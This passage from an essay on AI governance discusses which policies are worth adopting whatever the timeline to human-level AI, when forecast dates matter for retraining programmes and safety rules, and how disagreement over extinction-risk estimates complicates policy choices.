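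Several policies that Sarma and colleagues recommend are worthwhile almost regardless of when human-level AI arrives. Whether it comes in 2030 or 2050, governments need people who understand AI, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to coordinate with other countries. Governments can wait for events before adopting other policies, instead of relying on forecasts. An AI system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security rules should depend on what tests show AI can do.

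Dates matter more for measures that take years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can wait for signs of job losses before paying for large retraining programmes, but that setting up such programmes and better unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government might reasonably put this work off if it thinks rapid automation within two decades has a 5% chance, but probably shouldn't if it thinks the chance is 35%. Dates also matter for strict safety rules that make sense only if advanced AI is close, because otherwise the rules can burden small companies and open-source projects for little benefit.

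One might argue for acting as if AI will come early, because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues give this argument some weight but warn that, taken far enough, it can justify almost any amount of spending. The table limits it somewhat, because a precaution must save enough to justify its cost at the probability we actually believe.

Policies against extinction are different, because the possible loss is so large that even a small chance could justify drastic action. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the choice of policy could then depend on whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, and that we can't use a track record to determine which is correct. Better dates would do little to settle this. The rule and the survey differ by a factor of 2.4 on the chance of HLMI by 2042, while estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of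 100 or more. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities, and promotes other ways of handling the uncertainty.
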